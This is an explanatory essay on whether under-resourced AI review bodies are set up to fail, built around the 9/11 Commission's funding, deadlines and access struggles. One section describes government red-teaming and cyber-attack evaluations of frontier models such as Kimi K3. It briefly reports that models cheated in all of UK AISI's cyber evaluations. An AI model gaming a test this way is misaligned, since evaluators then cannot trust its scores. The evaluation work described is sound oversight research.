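# Are under-resourced government AI review bodies set up to fail? The 9/11 Commission comparison

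## What bodies review AI for governments, and what counts as failure?

Governments that want to understand artificial intelligence usually assign the work to a review body, which is a panel, commission or office that examines AI and reports its findings. Some of these bodies last a few months and others are permanent. Many have little money and few legal powers, so they may be unable to do the job.

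Thomas Kean and Lee Hamilton led the 9/11 Commission, the US inquiry into the terrorist attacks of September 11, 2001. *Without Precedent* (Kean, Hamilton and Rhodes, 2006), their account of the Commission, opens with the words "We were set up to fail." The Commission started late, lost its first two leaders within weeks, and was initially given eighteen months and $3 million. About a page later, the book says the Commission succeeded. People in Washington now cite the Commission as a model for AI. *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue* (Baird, 2026) calls it a precedent and proposes that Congress create an AI commission that would make its first report in six months.

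### The kinds of review body

A commission of inquiry, such as the 9/11 Commission, is a temporary body that establishes what happened or what a government should do, then reports and closes. A legislative panel consists of sitting lawmakers, like the 2024 House Task Force on Artificial Intelligence, which according to Government Technology produced 253 pages with 66 key findings and 89 recommendations. An expert advisory panel gathers specialists to summarize the evidence. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired the panel behind the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, whose interim edition came out in May 2024.

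An AI safety institute is a permanent government office that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks, usually without the power to regulate. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), for example, opened in 2023. An accident investigator works out why something went wrong after it happens. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) does this for transport. Its *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives the agency's first account of how a Waymo driverless car went past a school bus in Austin, Texas. Some lawmakers want an investigator with a wider remit. *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported one such proposal in November.

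### What a government test of a frontier model involves

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time, and no model keeps that status for long. UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work* reported in mid-2026 that, on hacking tasks, recent models with publicly downloadable weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) performed about as well as closed frontier models from four to seven months earlier. The hijackings that the 9/11 Commission studied did not change while it worked, but a report on AI that takes eighteen months to write may describe models that downloadable ones have since overtaken.

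Testers combine several methods, listed in UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which draws on work with more than 30 frontier systems. The quickest are sets of questions that software marks. In agent tasks, the model works through a long problem by itself, such as breaking into a practice network. In red-teaming, specialists try to get a model past its own safeguards. Human uplift studies measure how much a model adds to what a person could do without it. In one, non-experts who used frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory procedure for recovering a virus, compared with a group that had only the internet.

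One example is a joint British and American test of Kimi K3, a model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released on July 16, 2026. UK AISI and CAISI (the US Commerce Department's AI testing center, since renamed CAISSI) published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) a week later. The testers first gave the model 41 recent flaws in the software that runs web code inside the Chrome browser and asked it to turn each one into a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32%, against 24% for GLM-5.2, previously the strongest downloadable model at such work. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, the ability to run arbitrary code on the target, which the best models achieved for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

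The next test was a 32-step attack on a simulated company network of about 20 machines. A human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it. On average, Kimi K3 got to step 17 and the best US models got to step 28.5. Kimi K3 finished the whole attack in one attempt out of ten.

The testers acknowledge that the test was far from real life. The network had no defenders, tripping an alarm carried no penalty, and the network's builders had deliberately included a way through. The testers also ran only some of their usual tests because of how the model was hosted. For the closed American models in the comparison, they switched off safeguards to see the models' full capability, a step that presumably needs the developer's cooperation.

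A review body's budget can also affect its results. UK AISI found that raising an AI agent's computing limit changes its measured capability, so a tester with less money may underrate a model without knowing it. The institute also found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A score alone is therefore weak evidence, and reviewers also have to read what the model did.

The timing of tests also matters, because a warning before release can still change what a company ships, but a company cannot recall a model's weights once it has published them. The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* describes testing models both before and after release and giving developers the findings so they can strengthen safeguards. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the US center will examine models from Google, Microsoft and xAI before release.

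### Three claims inside one phrase

"Set up to fail" can mean that a body started in bad conditions, that somebody wanted it to fail, or that it did fail. These meanings are easy to confuse, but each needs different evidence. Founding laws and budgets show the starting conditions. Showing intent requires papers or testimony from the people who founded the body. Judging failure requires the finished report and usually some years in which to check it.

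Kean and Hamilton say outright that the 9/11 Commission worked under bad conditions. Their book is more careful about whether anyone intended it to fail, and only reports "grumbling around Washington" that it was "doomed—if not designed—to fail". Kean went further in a remark quoted in History News Network's *When Government Writes History*, sarcastically describing a recipe for failure in which party leaders appoint five people from each side to examine a controversial topic. Both men deny that the Commission actually failed.

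Poor working conditions don't prove that anyone wanted a review body to fail. Kean and colleagues say the 9/11 Commission got eighteen months as a compromise between Republicans, who wanted one year, and Democrats, who wanted two. Kirkus Reviews stresses a partisan motive, saying Republicans wanted the Commission gone well before the 2004 presidential election. That may be true, but wanting an inquiry to finish early is different from wanting it to get things wrong. Poor conditions don't prove that a body failed either, if Kean and Hamilton are right about how their own work turned out, though they are hardly neutral judges.

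Intending a review body to fail doesn't mean that it will be under-resourced or that it will fail. A minister who wants an AI inquiry to come to nothing could give it ample money and five years, then wait for the public to lose interest. The members might still write a good report. An inquiry with ample money and time and sincere backers can also fail, for example because its experts believed the wrong witness.

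Bad conditions may still make failure more likely without guaranteeing it. Finding out whether they do requires comparing many inquiries, including some that had plenty of time and money, rather than studying one commission.

### The starting constraints

The Commission's early troubles came from four constraints: a late start, replacement members, a short term and a small budget. These apply directly to a temporary inquiry but need some adapting for a permanent institute.

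An inquiry starts late when months pass between the event and the first day of work, while memories fade and officials settle on a version of what happened. Congress took more than a year to create the 9/11 Commission. An institute that is already open can be late only for a particular model, when its testers get access after release, as with Kimi K3, rather than weeks before.

Kean and Hamilton were substituted members, meaning they replaced first choices who had withdrawn. The closest equivalent in an institute is turnover among directors and technical staff, and a shortage of specialists may hurt more than a change of director. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) describes a bill that would cap the number of "critical technical experts" the US center could hire.

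A term is too short if it ends before the work is finished. Kean and colleagues call their eighteen months insufficient; Baird would allow six, though only for an initial report. Institutes have no closing date, but their funding is yearly and a minister may be able to rewrite their mandate (the official statement of what a body is to examine). According to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which houses the US AI Safety Institute, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick "re-established" it as CAISI in June 2025. Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) described a shift toward the potential of commercial AI, with safety evaluations continuing. A commission created by an act of Congress can at least expect its questions to stay the same until it reports.

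Budgets are the hardest to compare. Congress gave the US center up to $10 million for fiscal 2026, but that isn't directly comparable to the Commission's $3 million. The center's money is for one year of a permanent testing office that needs computing power, while the Commission's was the opening budget of a one-off inquiry more than twenty years ago. Official budgets also leave out some resources. The *Final Report* of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), a temporary body, thanks government departments for lending it civilian and military staff. A more useful comparison is how much each body has for each task it must do.

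Kean and Hamilton stressed two further limits, and both apply to AI with little change. One is a very broad mandate. The law told the Commission to examine seven named subjects, from intelligence agencies to commercial aviation, plus anything else it judged relevant, and each added subject left less of the eighteen months for the others. Reviews of AI can easily become just as broad. The House task force's report, as Lawfare summarizes it, covers government use of AI, energy, agriculture, healthcare and financial services. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists the US center's tasks, which include testing American models, tracking foreign ones, helping industry write voluntary standards and representing US interests abroad.

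The other is uncertain access, meaning that a body cannot be sure of obtaining documents, witnesses or AI models. The 9/11 Commission could issue subpoenas, which are legal orders to hand over documents or to testify. Each subpoena needed the agreement of the chair and vice-chair or the votes of six of the ten members, so neither party could act alone. CAISI relies on voluntary agreements with developers, and a company that dislikes the terms can decline. A developer may show more to a tester who cannot punish it, but it may also withhold access when it has something to hide.

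### Four tests of a review body's work

Findings can be weak because they are inaccurate, leave out part of the mandate, or are worded to avoid naming who was responsible. The first three tests are based on these weaknesses.

A report is accurate if later evidence supports it. A fair judge separates errors the members could have caught from errors nobody could have caught at the time, and judges only the final version. For example, the NTSB marks its account of the Waymo incident as preliminary and subject to change. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, expects the final report to take 12 to 24 months.

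To check coverage, one can compare a body's mandate with its report's table of contents and look for gaps. The House task force's report makes this easier because it has an appendix on areas for future exploration.

Candour means naming whoever was responsible, which for an institute is the developer whose model or safeguards fell short. The Kimi K3 assessment passes because it names the model and reports that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* is less candid. Testers found vulnerabilities in every system they examined, but the report does not set out to compare particular models or developers, so readers cannot tell whose safeguards are worst. An institute that depends on companies' goodwill has an obvious reason to leave out such comparisons, but the public knows less as a result.

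The fourth test is uptake, meaning how far governments or companies act on the recommendations. It should be treated separately because it depends mostly on other people. After a midair collision near Washington killed 67 people in January 2025, the NTSB issued 75 findings and 50 recommendations. Six months after the final report, Homendy (2026), in *Statement from NTSB Chairwoman Jennifer Homendy on the open recommendations*, was still pressing for action on those that remained open. The delay doesn't show whether the findings were right. Uptake also takes a long time to measure. The House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence's *Review of the 9/11 Commission Report* (2026) credits the Commission with sweeping reforms, including a new Director of National Intelligence, but still lists gaps 25 years after the attacks.

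A review can pass some of the tests and fail others, as an invented case shows. Suppose an AI system wrongly stops welfare payments to 40,000 households, and the government gives a commission one year to find out why it happened, who ignored the warnings, and whether other departments use the same system. The commission traces the fault to a bad data feed, which engineers later confirm. It blames the ignored warnings on "a culture of haste", names no official, and does not get to the other departments. Parliament adopts all eleven of its recommendations within months. The commission passes on accuracy and uptake but fails on candour and part of its coverage. If an auditor with the same mandate got the cause right, named the deputy minister who ignored the warnings, and found the same system in two more departments, but the government did not act on the findings, that review would fail only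 on uptake.

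## What did the 9/11 Commission's leaders say about how it was set up?

Kean and Hamilton's account starts in October 2001, a month after the attacks and more than a year before either man joined the Commission. That month, Democratic senators Joe Lieberman and Robert Torricelli and Republican senator John McCain proposed an independent inquiry. President George W. Bush signed the law creating one on November 27, 2002, 442 days after the attacks. Kean and Hamilton describe this period as a series of "false starts" and attribute the delay mainly to White House opposition and to another inquiry that was already running.

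### Why it took 442 days

The White House argued that Congress was already investigating and that a second inquiry would distract the government from the war on terrorism. Tom Daschle, then the Senate majority leader, said Vice President Dick Cheney phoned him in January 2002 to ask for no investigation at all. Vanity Fair reported his account in *Truth and the 9/11 Commission*, an editor's letter openly hostile to the administration.

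The House and Senate intelligence committees ran Congress's investigation, the Joint Inquiry, from February to December 2002. Kean and Hamilton think it did "excellent work". It revealed, for instance, that two hijackers known to the CIA had lived for months in Southern California under their own names. But the two committees oversaw only the intelligence agencies, so they could not investigate airport security, border control, diplomacy or the emergency response. They also had more leads than they could pursue before their time ran out at the end of the year.

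The Joint Inquiry also had trouble getting access to records and witnesses. The White House cited the separation of powers and refused to hand over National Security Council records or the president's daily intelligence briefings. Condoleezza Rice, the national security adviser, did not testify. Roll Call's *9/11 Report Shows Hill Investigator Got Snubbed* (2003) describes how two agencies let the inquiry's staff copy out notes word for word but not take the files away. The agencies later agreed to release some files, then backed out after the inquiry signaled it would accept. Hamilton, who testified before the inquiry, told its members he favored an independent commission. "I don't think you've finished the job," he said, in footage from the broadcaster PBA.

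Kean and Hamilton credit the victims' families with breaking the deadlock. One of them was Mary Fetchet, a Connecticut social worker whose son died in the World Trade Center. She first hosted other families at her house, and later explained compensation rules to an auditorium full of them. Families like hers already knew one another and their members of Congress, and they used those connections to campaign for a commission, holding a large rally in Washington in June 2002. The White House gave way in September, and its press secretary, Ari Fleischer, said the families had made "compelling arguments". Congress and the White House then bargained over the terms for two more months.

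### Second-choice leaders

Under the founding law, U.S. Congress' *Public Law 107-306*, the president appointed the chair and Democratic leaders in Congress chose the vice-chair. Each party's leader in each house picked two more members, for a total of five Republicans and five Democrats. Nobody who worked for a federal, state or local government could serve. At the National Press Club (2006), Kean called the congressional leaders who chose the members "the most partisan people in Washington".

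Bush's first choice as chair was Henry Kissinger, a former secretary of state. The Democrats chose George Mitchell, a former Senate majority leader. Mitchell resigned on December 11, citing the workload and possible conflicts with his law firm, according to CNN's *September 11 Commission Fast Facts*. Kissinger left two days later. The historian Ernest May, the Commission's senior adviser, wrote for History News Network that Kissinger stepped down because the families demanded the names of his consulting firm's clients. The families had campaigned hardest for the Commission, but they presumably thought an inquiry under Kissinger would be worth less.

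Bush appointed Kean on December 16. Kean had been governor of New Jersey, but he had never worked in Washington and had been out of government for years. When the White House told him he would need a SCIF, a secure room for reading secret documents, he thought it meant a small boat. Hamilton had spent 34 years in the House and had chaired its intelligence committee.

Max Cleland, a former Democratic senator, left the commission in December 2003. Bob Kerrey, another former Democratic senator, replaced him about five months before the original deadline. Two months later, Kerrey told a newspaper that he might resign too, because of the White House's limits on what members could see.

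The change of leaders delayed the Commission only a little. Kean became chairman 19 days after Bush signed the law, and most of the delay came afterward.

### The mandate and the subpoena rule

Congress wanted a "full and complete accounting" of the attacks and of the country's readiness for them. Kean and Hamilton write that the law "instructed" them to examine the subjects on its list, though its wording is only that the investigation "may include" them. In practice they could hardly have dropped any, because an account of four hijackings without airlines or border control would have been incomplete. The law saved them some work on the intelligence agencies by requiring the Commission to start with the Joint Inquiry's findings and investigate only what that inquiry had missed, left unfinished or lacked the information to examine.

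The bargaining over the subpoena rule was about whether to require five votes or six. A threshold of five would have let either party act by itself. A federal court could order anyone who ignored a subpoena to comply, and could punish a refusal as contempt. The Commission could also refer a case to a prosecutor by majority vote.

Kean and Hamilton valued the subpoena power partly as leverage in negotiations. The Commission nearly split over whether to use it against the White House. In the end, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions About the 9-11 Commission*, it issued three subpoenas, to the Federal Aviation Administration, the Defense Department and New York City, and settled all three without going to court.

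The Commission's leaders negotiated with the White House over access to the president's daily intelligence briefings. The White House at first refused, but later allowed a four-person team to read the briefings and the team briefed the other members. By March 2004 the Commission reported that it had seen every document it had asked for, more than two million pages. Slade Gorton, a Republican member, agreed that it had got everything, "but always after a lot of resistance and criticism".

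### How the eighteen months went

The eighteen-month compromise gave the report an awkward deadline of May 27, 2004, in the middle of the presidential campaign. A one-year deadline would have fallen in late 2003, before the election year, and a two-year deadline would have fallen just after the election.

The Commission's term also began before it was ready to work. When Kean and Hamilton first met, on December 18, 2002, they had no offices, staff or security clearances. The only headquarters was the hotel room of Philip Zelikow, the executive director, until Hamilton persuaded the CIA to lend them a secure office in Washington. According to May, Kean did not have the clearances he needed to read pre-attack intelligence reports until mid-March.

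The table counts days from the signing of the law. The original term was about 547 days.

| Date | Event | Days since signing | Share of original term |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 16, 2002 | Bush appoints Kean | 19 | 3% |
| March 31, 2003 | First public hearing | 124 | 23% |
| July 8, 2003 | First interim report | 223 | 41% |
| March 16, 2004 | Bush signs the extension | 475 | 87% |
| May 27, 2004 | Original deadline | 547 | 100% |
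| July 22, 2004 | Final report | 603 | 110% |

Nearly a quarter of the commission's term had passed before its first hearing. Tim Roemer, a Democratic member who had also served on the Joint Inquiry, complained of a disturbingly slow start in an interview with TIME (2003). But by mid-March, May and Zelikow had written a detailed outline, which the final report largely followed.

In its July interim report, the 9/11 Commission (2003) was still worried about getting secret documents. It said that nobody had refused a request, but that the next few weeks would decide whether the documents came in time to meet the deadline.

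Congress could have avoided part of the problem by counting the Commission's eighteen months from its first meeting. It had done this for an earlier commission, on gambling, which had two years from its first meeting. The full 9/11 Commission first met in late January 2003, so its deadline would have been late July 2004. The deadline ended up at almost exactly that time, after a fight that took up much of the Commission's last winter.

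### From $3 million to $15 million

The law let the Commission draw up to $3 million in initial funding from the intelligence budget, which also paid for agencies it was about to investigate. Kean and Hamilton call the sum "dramatically insufficient". A U.S. Senate committee report on an earlier bill for a commission contains the same figure, so the low budget didn't originate in the final bargaining with the White House.

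Complaints about the commission's funding began before its members had all met. In a January 2003 speech archived by the Federation of American Scientists, one senator called the funding "grossly inadequate". OODA Loop's *Sept. 11 Panel Faces Several Pressures* reported that Jon Corzine, a Democratic senator from New Jersey, proposed doubling it to $6 million.

In March the commissioners asked for an extra $11 million, mainly to pay for about sixty staff. TIME reported that the original $3 million would run out around August 2003, nine months before the report was due. The White House left the request out of a $75 billion bill to pay for the war in Iraq. Stephen Push, a leader of the victims' families, told the magazine that the White House saw this as a convenient way of letting the Commission fail. A Republican member warned that it would look as if the administration had something to hide.

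The White House softened its position within a day of TIME's questions. Lieberman and seven other senators continued to press for the full amount in letters, according to the Senate Governmental Affairs Committee's *Lieberman Seeks Funds To Keep 9-11 Commision* (2003). On April 3, in the White House's *Text of a Letter from the President to the Speaker* (2003), Bush told Congress he would transfer $9 million. The Office of Management and Budget (2003) had found the money in emergency funds previously given to the Small Business Administration.

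The $9 million was only an offer, though accounts of the Commission often stop there. Government Technology reported that Congress then granted the full $11 million, bringing the total to $14 million. Another $1 million in 2004 raised it to $15 million, five times the opening budget.

Even that total leaves out some of the Commission's resources. The law allowed federal employees to work for the Commission while their own agencies kept paying them, and some of its nearly 80 staff did so. These employees were especially attractive because the deadline was short and many of them already had security clearances. May estimated that at least half of the professional staff came from national security agencies or from the congressional committees that oversaw intelligence.

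### Sixty more days

In March 2003 Kean firmly opposed asking for more time unless the Commission could not do its job without it. He told TIME that a delay of two or three months would put the report in the middle of the election season. By January 2004 it was obvious to the Commission's allies that it needed more time, and McCain was losing patience. Salon's *Playing politics with the 9/11 commission* (2004) quoted him as saying, "They've got to have the guts to formally request it."

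The Commission asked for a sixty-day extension. Bush and the Republican Speaker of the House, Dennis Hastert, both refused at first, but Bush changed his mind in early February, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Bush Grants Extension to 9/11 Commission*. McCain and Lieberman proposed a bill that would have extended the deadline to January 10, 2005 and added $6 million. The families also wanted more than sixty days. But a spokesman for the Commission replied that its staff thought two months would be enough, according to Government Executive's *Bush supports deadline extension for Sept. 11 commission* (2004).

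Hastert still opposed extending the commission's deadline. He said Congress needed time to act on the report, and he did not want it caught up in the election. McCain and Lieberman responded by blocking a highway bill. Without that bill, nearly 5,000 Transportation Department workers faced being sent home without pay the next Monday, according to CBS News' *9-11 Panel Deadline Extension Set*. Hastert gave in that Friday, but he was still annoyed with the White House several days later. "I don't know what deals they cut," he said, according to Government Executive's *House speaker 'chagrined' at Bush backing of 9/11 panel extension* (2004).

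U.S. Congress' *Public Law 108-207* (2004) gave the Commission two more months to report but cut the time it had to close down from sixty days to thirty, which extended its existence by only about a month. Kristen Breitweiser, whose husband died in the World Trade Center, had worried about such a cut because members needed the closing period to testify and lobby for their recommendations. Bush signed the extension only 72 days before the original May deadline, so the staff had spent most of the investigation working toward that date.

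### Were other inquiries richer?

Critics of the White House often compared the $3 million with the cost of other inquiries. Vanity Fair gave the usual examples: $5 million for a commission on casino gambling, and $50 million each for the inquiries into the loss of the space shuttle Columbia and into Whitewater, a failed property deal involving Bill and Hillary Clinton.

The figure for the gambling commission is right. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Commissions*, a 2019 survey of how Congress has funded such bodies, lists two payments totaling $5 million. Adjusted for inflation, the 9/11 Commission started with about half as much. The gambling commission also had a far smaller job, with a staff of ten, according to the 2014 *Congressional Commissions*. But by the end, the 9/11 Commission had received three times as much as the gambling commission, before adjusting for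 inflation.

The Columbia figure is misleading. *NASA's Space Shuttle Columbia* (Smith, 2003) explains that Congress gave NASA $50 million for the investigation and remedial work. NASA expected recovery and investigation alone to cost $152.5 million that year. The actual cost was therefore much higher than critics said, but it included work on the wreckage, which the 9/11 Commission did not have to do.

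Columbia is a better comparison for speed. NASA created its investigation board within hours of the accident, and the board reported 206 days later. By the same point after September 11, Congress was still months away from creating the Commission. NASA could move quickly because its own administrator appointed the members. Congress objected that the board was not independent, and NASA rewrote its charter three times in response, but doubts remained. Negotiating the kind of independence that NASA's board lacked took up part of the 442 days between the attacks and the creation of the 9/11 Commission.

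The Whitewater independent counsel had spent $52 million by September 1999, according to the audit office of Congress (GAO, 2000). That covered five years of work by a prosecutor's office that investigated much more than the property deal. Fox News later reported a final cost of about $70 million.

The $3 million opening budget was less strange than these examples suggest. It was normal, even generous, for a panel that would hold some hearings and write a report. The 2019 survey lists 44 other commissions that Congress set up to study or investigate something, and 34 of them received less than $3 million in the payments it could trace. The National Commission on Terrorism got $839,500 in 1999. But $3 million was far too little for an investigation that needed 80 people, and Congress seems to have budgeted for the Commission as if it were an ordinary panel.

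### The leaders' verdict

Kean and Hamilton never took back the claim that they were set up to fail, but they apply it to the Commission's start. Their opening chapter credits "remarkable people and circumstances" for what followed. Hamilton told the National Press Club in 2006 that "the system worked in the end", though not easily. The Commission had ended up with five times its original $3 million budget and more than its original eighteen months, so its success, however one rates the report, can't show that the original terms would have been enough.

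Kean and Hamilton give the victims' families much of the credit for those changes. In the Wilson Center's *9/11 Twenty Years Later* (2021), Kean called the families "the wind in our sails". He estimated that he and Hamilton had testified to Congress at least forty times, always with family members in the audience, and said the families helped whenever the Commission needed more money or time.

Their other explanation is how they worked together. When Kean first phoned Hamilton, he promised they would make every decision jointly. This surprised Hamilton, who was used to a Congress where the majority finished its work before showing it to the minority. The two refused to appear on television without each other, and other members began pairing up across party lines in the same way. Hamilton joked in 2006 that if he had been chairman, the report would have come out six months sooner, with ten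 separate opinions.

Kean and Hamilton led the commission together only because the first choices, Kissinger and Mitchell, had dropped out. Hamilton agreed to serve as vice-chair while Kissinger was still chairman, and remembered Kissinger making it very clear who would be in charge. When Kean was asked in 2021 about working across party lines, he said Mitchell was a good man but had been a Democratic leader in the Senate and had a different approach. "I'm not sure I could have worked that way with him," he said.

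## Did those constraints weaken the 9/11 Commission's findings?

The Commission published its final report on July 22, 2004, and all ten members signed it without dissent. According to the report's *Preface*, the Commission had reviewed more than 2.5 million pages of documents, interviewed more than 1,200 people in ten countries and heard 160 witnesses in public. Ernest May wrote for History News Network that readers bought about two million copies of the report over the next eight months and downloaded it another 6.9 million times.

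Most of the Commission's interviews came late. In *Shenon-Zelikow Correspondence about the 9/11 Commission*, a collection of emails with a New York Times reporter, executive director Zelikow (2008) recalled that the staff's interview with him, on October 8, 2003, was one of the first. More than half of the original eighteen months had passed by then. He also recalled calculating that the Commission needed about four times its opening budget, so it could hardly have carried out 1,200 interviews without the extra money.

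Kean and Hamilton admitted in the preface that they had not found "every relevant piece of paper". May describes a less obvious limit, which is that the papers the Commission collected were about terrorism and showed little of what else officials were dealing with at the time. In the National Security Council's files, the staff mostly read memos by Richard Clarke, the White House counterterrorism chief. In 1998 Clarke had drawn up an elaborate plan against al-Qaeda, the group behind the attacks. The staff had to ask President Bill Clinton and his national security adviser, Sandy Berger, to learn that neither remembered hearing of it.

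### What happened to the 41 recommendations

The report made 41 recommendations. The best known was to put one official, a Director of National Intelligence, in charge of the intelligence agencies. Another was to create a National Counterterrorism Center, where the agencies would share analysis and plan together. Bush signed a law creating both in December 2004, less than five months after the report came out. In *9/11 Commission*, Falkenrath (2005), who had been a deputy homeland security adviser in the Bush White House, called the law "a direct consequence" of the Commission's work.

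Kean had listed the election-year deadline as part of the recipe for failure, but it probably helped the Commission. John Kerry, Bush's opponent, tried to outdo him in promising to carry out the recommendations quickly, according to a review of Shenon's book for History News Network. Zelikow had wanted the report out before the vote because he thought the Commission had a civic duty to let voters read it first.

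The Commission closed on August 21, 2004, but its members continued as a private group, the 9/11 Public Discourse Project. Government Executive's *Bureaucracy hinders 9/11 commission recommendations* (2006) describes Kean and Hamilton running it with a tiny staff from a Washington office. In December 2005 the group graded the government on each recommendation in *Final Report on 9/11 Commission Recommendations* (Kean, Hamilton and colleagues, 2005). It gave one A-minus, twelve grades in the B range, nine in the C range, twelve Ds and five Fs, and marked two items incomplete. The two new intelligence offices each got a B, and screening airline passengers against the full terrorist watchlist got an F. "No parent would be happy with this report card," said Jamie Gorelick, a Democratic member, as EHS Today reported.

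Falkenrath thought the grades were superficial. The former commissioners could no longer read secret files or compel testimony, so he asked how they could know that the FBI deserved a C. He also wondered whether they were grading real progress or only whether the government had followed their advice. His objection about access is fair for the FBI grade, but many of the other grades didn't depend on secret information. For example, anyone could check whether Congress had changed the formula for distributing homeland security grants, a 
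recommendation that got an F.

A second law, the Implementing Recommendations of the 9/11 Commission Act of August 2007, acted on some of the recommendations that had received failing grades in 2005. It tied more of the grant money to risk and required the government to publish the total intelligence budget.

By 2021 Hamilton believed that governments had adopted almost all of the recommendations, though some states had done better than others. Kean told the Wilson Center that New Jersey had only just written to tell him he would need a more secure driver's license, nearly two decades after the Commission proposed one. Both men still regretted one large failure, which was that Congress had not concentrated its oversight of intelligence as they had asked. Hamilton said 10 or 12 committees were "mucking around in" intelligence. Kean admitted that Slade Gorton, another member of the Commission,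 had been right to warn them that Congress would never agree. Kean also believed the country had avoided another major attack partly because of the recommendations, but that is much harder to establish than whether they were adopted.

The Commission's influence is poor evidence that its findings were sound, because Congress passed the first law long before anyone could check the findings behind it. Some gaps were already visible in 2004, and several others have emerged since.

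### Detainees and the CIA's tapes

Much of the report's account of the plot came from captured al-Qaeda members, including Khalid Sheikh Mohammed, who planned it. The Commission never met any of them. The CIA supplied written reports of their interrogations and put some of the staff's questions to the prisoners, but the Commission could not control when or how the questions were asked, or talk to the interrogators. According to the New York Review of Books, members also could not look into how the CIA was treating the prisoners. By NBC News's count, more than a quarter of the report's footnotes refer to interrogations of people on whom the CIA used its harshest methods.

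The Commission warned readers about this on page 146 of its report, in a passage quoted in JURIST's *CIA obstructed 9/11 Commission probe* (2008). The warning didn't mention that the CIA had videotaped the interrogations of two prisoners in 2002, because the Commission didn't know. The CIA kept the tapes throughout the Commission's life without disclosing them, then destroyed them in 2005. When this came out, Kean and Hamilton called it "obstruction" in the New York Times.

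The CIA replied that it would have handed over the tapes if the Commission had asked for them specifically. John McLaughlin, the agency's deputy director at the time, denied holding anything back. Zelikow reviewed the Commission's requests and found that it had asked repeatedly, and in detail, for information about the interrogations. A senior CIA official had answered that the agency had produced everything requested. The CIA's defense is weak because the Commission could not have asked for particular tapes without knowing they existed.

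Withheld access is clearly the main cause of this gap. Extra months or money would not have revealed the tapes. But May thinks the members could have got access to the prisoners if they had fought for it, and he faults them only on this point. Other agencies did give way under pressure. The FBI was reluctant to open its case files until the Commission's leaders and staff insisted in meetings with its director, Robert Mueller. May could be too confident, though, because the CIA had a stronger excuse. It said that outsiders might disrupt ongoing interrogations. The Commission's staff never fully trusted the interrogation reports and, where they could, often relied instead on testimony given in open court at earlier terrorism trials.

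### Files the staff nearly missed

The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, was one of the more helpful agencies. Even so, the staff found NSA material about Iran and al-Qaeda only near the end of the investigation. The CIA had left that material out of its assessments for policymakers. Shenon, the reporter who questioned Zelikow by email, understood that staff members then rushed to NSA headquarters on a Saturday in June or July 2004 to read the original reports, and Zelikow did not correct the date.

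If Shenon had the month right, the trip took place after the original deadline of May 27. Without the extension, the Iran evidence would probably not have been in the report. Even with the extension, Zelikow said, the Commission could only set out questions and ask the government to answer them.

Lack of time may not be the whole explanation. Staff members told Shenon that nobody had explored the NSA archives properly, and Shenon suspected that one of their colleagues was to blame. Zelikow conceded that the staff might not have read the files as thoroughly as he would have liked. But he argued that anything the NSA had thought significant would also have appeared in the wider intelligence assessments, which the staff studied closely. The Iran material is a counterexample, because the CIA had left it out of those assessments.

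The staff came close to a worse mistake over White House records. Berger and Clarke said that Clinton had authorized the CIA to kill Osama bin Laden, al-Qaeda's leader. CIA director George Tenet and others at the agency said Clinton had authorized only a capture attempt, in which bin Laden might die. The documents seemed to support the CIA's account, and the staff believed it. Early in 2004, Berger urged them to look again.

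Zelikow and two of the Commission's lawyers went to the National Archives and compared every draft of the order. The staff had been working from a version dated December 21, 1998. Clinton had approved different wording on December 24, which allowed the CIA to kill bin Laden if it could not capture him. The White House's cumbersome process for producing documents had left gaps, for example because officials didn't copy some documents they took for duplicates. Zelikow saw no sign that this was deliberate, but the Commission had to win another argument with the White House before it could search the originals.

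### The Saudi leads

Fifteen of the nineteen hijackers were Saudi. Congress's earlier Joint Inquiry had written 28 pages about possible Saudi help for the hijackers, which the government kept secret. Bob Graham, the senator who co-chaired that inquiry, considered the pages strong evidence that Saudi agents had supported at least two of the hijackers. The Commission found no evidence that the Saudi government had funded the attacks. Graham was not persuaded and called for a new investigation in 2012. The government released the 28 pages in 2016, with some passages still blacked out.

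Zelikow agreed that the pages contained important leads, but he objected that the Joint Inquiry had not interviewed any Saudis and so could not reach firm conclusions about what they had done. He planned a trip to Saudi Arabia for October 2003 to question several of them, and asked Condoleezza Rice to help arrange it through the Saudi ambassador. An American subpoena cannot force a foreign government to produce people or files, so the Commission depended on Saudi goodwill. He also thought critics had neglected more ominous findings about two Yemenis, whose contacts the staff had investigated "about as far as a set of outside investigators could". More time might have helped, though he does not say so.

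### False accounts of the air defense

For more than two years, officials from the Federal Aviation Administration and the military's air defense command gave an inaccurate account of how they had responded to the hijackings. Air defense officers testified that they began tracking United Flight 93 at 9:16 a.m., twelve minutes before the hijackers took it over. The command's tapes showed that the military never had any of the hijacked planes in its sights. At one point it was chasing a plane that had already hit the World Trade Center.

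The Commission obtained this evidence with subpoenas and corrected the story in its report, but it could not settle whether the officials had lied. Zelikow said the staff came to suspect that people who knew the records well had deliberately made up a detailed account. After some debate, the members sent the matter to the inspectors general of the Defense and Transportation departments, who investigate misconduct inside their own departments, instead of to prosecutors. According to Zelikow, the inspectors reportedly decided more than two years later that the officials had been negligent but had not committed a crime.

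### New York

New York City was uncooperative too. When Zelikow first visited City Hall, officials told him that the city had not caused the attack and the Commission should leave it alone. But at the Commission's New York hearings in May 2004, the commissioners themselves held back.

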